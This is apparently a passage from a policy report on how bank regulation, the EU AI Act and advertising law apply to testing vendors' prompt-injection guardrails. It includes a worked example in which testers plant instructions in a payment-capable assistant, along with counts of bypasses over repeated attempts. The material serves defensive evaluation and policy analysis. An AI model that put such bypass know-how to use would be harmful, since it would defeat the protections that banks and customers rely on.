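Supervisors can read a bank's test results, which outsiders almost never see, so they could supply some of the evidence that other buyers lack. But under most rules the results stay with the bank, the vendor and the regulator, and some rules don't cover guardrails.

### Model risk management in the United States

Model risk management is the set of rules by which banks document, test and independently review the models they use. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under SR 11-7, vendors were supposed to give banks test results showing that a product worked, explain where it might not, and keep reporting on its performance.

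In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains its text, says supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

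SR 26-2 still expects banks to validate models they buy. For a purchased fraud model, validators first work out how it produces its scores and whether its design and training data suit the bank's payments. If the vendor keeps its code and data secret, comparing the model with another one may be more practical. Validators then compare its scores with actual outcomes, using disputed payments, and repeat the comparison as customers and conditions change. They need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to force changes. They can be the bank's own employees, so "independent validation" doesn't necessarily mean that an outside laboratory tested the model.

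This procedure fits fraud models better than guardrails. A missed prompt injection usually leaves no record, so validators have few real outcomes to compare with the guardrail's scores. The guidance doesn't mention tests by an attacker, but it does mention testing on data from a later period. For a guardrail, this could mean running July's attacks through a detector trained on attacks up to June. That would show how the detector handles newer attacks, but the people who wrote them probably weren't trying to beat that particular detector.

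The new guidance also omits SR 11-7's list of what vendors should provide. Under the new guidance, banks should understand a vendor's model, including its performance, but they have less to cite when a vendor refuses to share its results.

### Whether a guardrail counts as a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic rules, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A detector that gives each text a score between 0 and 1 seems to meet the definition, but guardrails that use a generative language model to produce their verdict seem to be excluded.

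The UK's rules are broader. SS1/23, a statement the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2023, took effect in May 2024. The Authority supervises British banks, and the statement applies to those with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model covers qualitative inputs and outputs as well as numbers, so a tool that reads text and outputs "block" would qualify. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. Banks must satisfy themselves that a vendor validated its model to the bank's standards, and must check the model's performance against their own outcomes.

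The table gives a literal reading of both texts. A bank's lawyers might disagree with parts of it.

| How the guardrail decides | United States, SR 26-2 | United Kingdom, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word patterns | Not a model | Not a model, but parts of the rules may apply if it is complex and important |
| Trained classifier that returns a score | Probably a model | Probably a model |
| Generative model that reads the text and gives a verdict | Outside the guidance | Probably a model |

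In the contract experiment by Heimann and colleagues, a general-purpose language model detected attacks far better than the free classifiers. An American bank that switched from a classifier to such a model might get better protection from a tool that the main guidance on validation doesn't cover. The bank would still need to govern the tool, but the footnote leaves the choice of controls to its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers are left to sort out many of the concerns about AI agents themselves.

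The agencies planned to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They had not yet done so in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong and how freely the system can act, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, suppliers and cybersecurity, but it creates no enforceable requirements (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

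Federal regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. This scrutiny probably makes banks test more carefully, but it doesn't help a hospital or retailer choosing the same guardrail, because examination findings are confidential.

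### Rules for outside suppliers

Under joint guidance from 2023, American banks remain responsible for work they hand to suppliers. They are supposed to investigate a supplier before signing a contract and monitor it afterwards, in proportion to the risk.

Banks don't always have the bargaining power to get evidence from vendors. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other industry groups after a meeting of banks, technology companies and regulators, reports that banks may be unable to get test results or performance data from large vendors. The groups want regulators not to penalise banks for lacking information they can't get from any vendor. That is fair to the banks, but it would weaken one of the few pressures on vendors to produce the information. The groups seem aware of this, since they also want a way for banks to report vendors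 that refuse. Some banks value detailed guidance because they can point to it in negotiations. One participant cited the removal of generative AI from the model guidance as an example of a damaging change.

Regulators can also examine suppliers directly. The OCC's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2025) says the OCC examines certain services to banks under the Bank Service Company Act, often jointly with the other agencies. But under the agencies' handbook for these examinations, a bank can receive a report on a supplier only after it has signed a contract with that supplier.

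The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to include rights to inspect the supplier in contracts for important functions. Supervisors receive the register, which isn't public.

DORA also requires some of the larger firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. The testers study who is likely to attack the firm, then attack its live systems for at least twelve weeks without most of the firm's defenders knowing. They can change tactics after each failure, so the test is much closer to an adaptive attack than anything in the American guidance. If a guardrail supports an important function, the contract must require the vendor to cooperate when a test includes its service.

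Even this test may reveal little about the guardrail. If the testers' goal is to make an unauthorised payment and they can trick an employee into revealing a password, they may never need to fool the bank's AI assistant. A firm that wants to learn about its guardrail has to make sure the plan includes attacks on it. After the test, the firm sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, and receives an attestation that it carried out the test properly. The attestation helps other authorities avoid repeating the test, but it doesn't certify that the firm or any of its suppliers is secure.

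### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to resist attack. Under Article 15, they must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the Act, "robustness" mostly means coping with errors and faults. Article 15(5) treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity and lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, among others.

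Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the same entry exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. A bank's loan model therefore has to meet Article 15, but its card-fraud model doesn't, even though thieves try to evade it every day. A guardrail for a bank's chatbot isn't on the list either. But if a lender builds one into a high-risk credit system, the guardrail's vendor generally has to agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and help needed to comply.

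For credit scoring, the developer checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. It must keep signed test reports for the authorities, and its instructions to users must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested the system for. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, those instructions also go into a public database. Of the rules covered here, this comes closest to making developers publish a claim about resistance to attack, but the developer chooses the test and judges the result.

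None of this applies yet. The requirements for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The delay was partly meant to allow time for technical standards, which are needed because the Act's word "appropriate" is so vague. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued a draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, in May 2026. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has sections on choosing relevant attacks, stating what the attacker knows, red teaming and acceptance criteria. A developer that followed them would at least have to write down a threat model. But the section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long,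 so developers can probably set the pass mark largely themselves. The draft has about a page on threats specific to generative AI.

CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, according to the listing for *prEN 18282* (2026), which leaves less than eleven months before the requirements start. The standard's main legal benefit is that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, but this applies only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft AI standard that passes the consultation can skip the final vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said that comments would then have to wait for the next version. If they skip the vote here, an objection raised this summer, such as that the attack tests are too easy, may not lead to any change until the second edition.

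The requirements for accuracy and robustness are less clear. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, describes a draft on both subjects, open for comment until January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed a draft on transparency under the same number, and none of the main European drafts it listed had robustness in its title. It also listed a published quality management standard, EN 18286, which governs a developer's procedures rather than how hard its system is to fool.

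### Advertising law

Advertising law applies directly to vendors, whether or not their product counts as a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. The evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of testing. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests show", must have that proof.

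A vague boast such as "world-class protection" probably needs no evidence. Gray Swan advertises that its guardrail has "the lowest bypass rate in the industry", which is a factual comparison and would need tests against competing products. Gray Swan may well have such tests, but the law requires it only to hold the evidence, not to publish it, so a buyer has to ask to see it.

The FTC has challenged a robustness claim in at least one AI case. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, of lacking adequate evidence for several claims, including that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video of someone's face. Holding up a photo is a form of evasion attack. IntelliVision settled, and the order bars it from making claims about detecting such tricks without competent and reliable testing.

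Two other cases involved problems that also affect guardrails. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. The company had trained the detector on academic writing, so the gap resembles PIGuard's uneven results on unfamiliar text. In November 2024 the FTC challenged Evolv's claims that the AI scanners it sells to schools detected weapons while ignoring harmless items. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Making the scanners more sensitive also caused more false alarms, as happens when a guardrail's threshold is adjusted to make it more sensitive.

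The FTC does not appear to have brought a public action over a prompt-injection guardrail, perhaps because missed injections rarely lead to complaints. Competitors are better placed to notice doubtful claims and can sue for false advertising under federal law, but a vendor that sues risks having the other side's lawyers examine its own numbers.

### One guardrail through a bank's approval

Suppose a large American bank wants a guardrail for an assistant that answers customers' questions and makes payments. The guardrail uses a trained classifier, so the bank treats it as a model. The numbers in this example are invented.

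1. **Inventory entry.** The bank records the product's owner, purpose, version and threshold, what content it checks, and what the assistant does if the guardrail stops responding. Because the assistant can move money, the bank rates the guardrail as high-risk.
2. **Vendor documents.** The vendor sends a security audit of its company, a description of the training data and a detection rate of 97%. The bank asks for the false-positive rate at the same threshold and for the results of adaptive attacks. It gets the first figure under a confidentiality agreement and no answer on the second, so it records the gap.
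3. **The bank's own tests.** The guardrail flags 60 of 20,000 harmless texts from the bank's systems, or 0.3%. Testers then try to plant instructions in 40 scenarios. They succeed in five on the first attempt, in 14 within ten attempts and in 23 within a hundred. The bank adds a rule that customers must confirm payments to new accounts outside the chat. When the testers try again, only one scenario ends in a lost payment. The bank records this separately, because it is mostly the new rule's achievement.
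4. **Independent review.** Validators who had no part in choosing the product notice that all the tests were in English, although many customers write in Spanish. On Spanish text, the guardrail flags 2% of harmless messages. They approve it for English only, for six months, with a limit on payments. If the business had been in a hurry, SR 26-2 would have allowed the bank to launch before the review was finished, with suitable limits.
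5. **Monitoring.** Each month, the bank reruns its harmless texts and adds new attacks. When the vendor releases a new version, the bank repeats the tests before switching.

| Evidence | Who normally sees it | Could any other buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Bank, examiners | No |
| Advertised 97% detection rate | Everyone, if the vendor publishes it | Yes |
| Vendor's audit and false-positive rate | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only by asking the vendor |
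| Success in 5, 14 and 23 of 40 scenarios | Bank, examiners, perhaps the vendor | No |
| Validators' report and conditions | Bank, examiners | No |
| Monthly results and retests | Bank, examiners | No |

The public sees the 97% figure and perhaps learns from the vendor's website that a large bank is a customer. The finding that testers got past the guardrail in more than half the scenarios stays private, although it would probably be the most useful number for the next buyer. The vendor can also advertise the sale without mentioning the confirmation rule or the payment limit.

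### Whether disclosure should be mandatory

Banks waste a lot of work by keeping test results private. If 200 banks each spend $40,000 testing the same guardrail, they spend $8 million in total, but each gets only a $40,000 test. If they shared a single $400,000 test, each would pay $2,000 for ten times as much testing. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners complain that banks already send much the same questions to the same vendors, and propose a shared assessment. Sharing documents would save money, but banks would learn more if the assessment also included the results of attacks. Each bank would still need to test its own settings.

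The main objection is that publishing weaknesses helps attackers. This is a good reason to delay publishing working attacks on a guardrail, since blocking one wording doesn't stop the others. It is also a reason not to reveal which bank uses which threshold.

The objection is weaker against publishing success rates. If attackers learn that one guardrail fails in 58% of scenarios within a hundred attempts and another in 20%, they may well target customers of the first, especially if its vendor lists them on its website. Those customers would be at greater risk until they switched or added other controls. But serious attackers can often measure a guardrail's weaknesses in private and most buyers can't, so secrecy probably hides more from buyers than from capable attackers. Regulators could reduce the remaining risk by giving existing customers the results a few months before publishing them.

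A duty to publish results could also punish vendors that test properly. If one vendor pays skilled people to attack its product for a month, and an equally good competitor runs an old list of attacks for an afternoon, the competitor will report fewer successful attacks and win customers. The first vendor would then have a reason to test less. To prevent this, a disclosure rule would have to set a minimum amount of skilled testing and require vendors to publish their test settings with the results. Somebody other than the vendor would also have to choose the testers. Such testing would be expensive for a small startup, so it might make sense to start with products that protect payments or other systems where a failure costs customers money.
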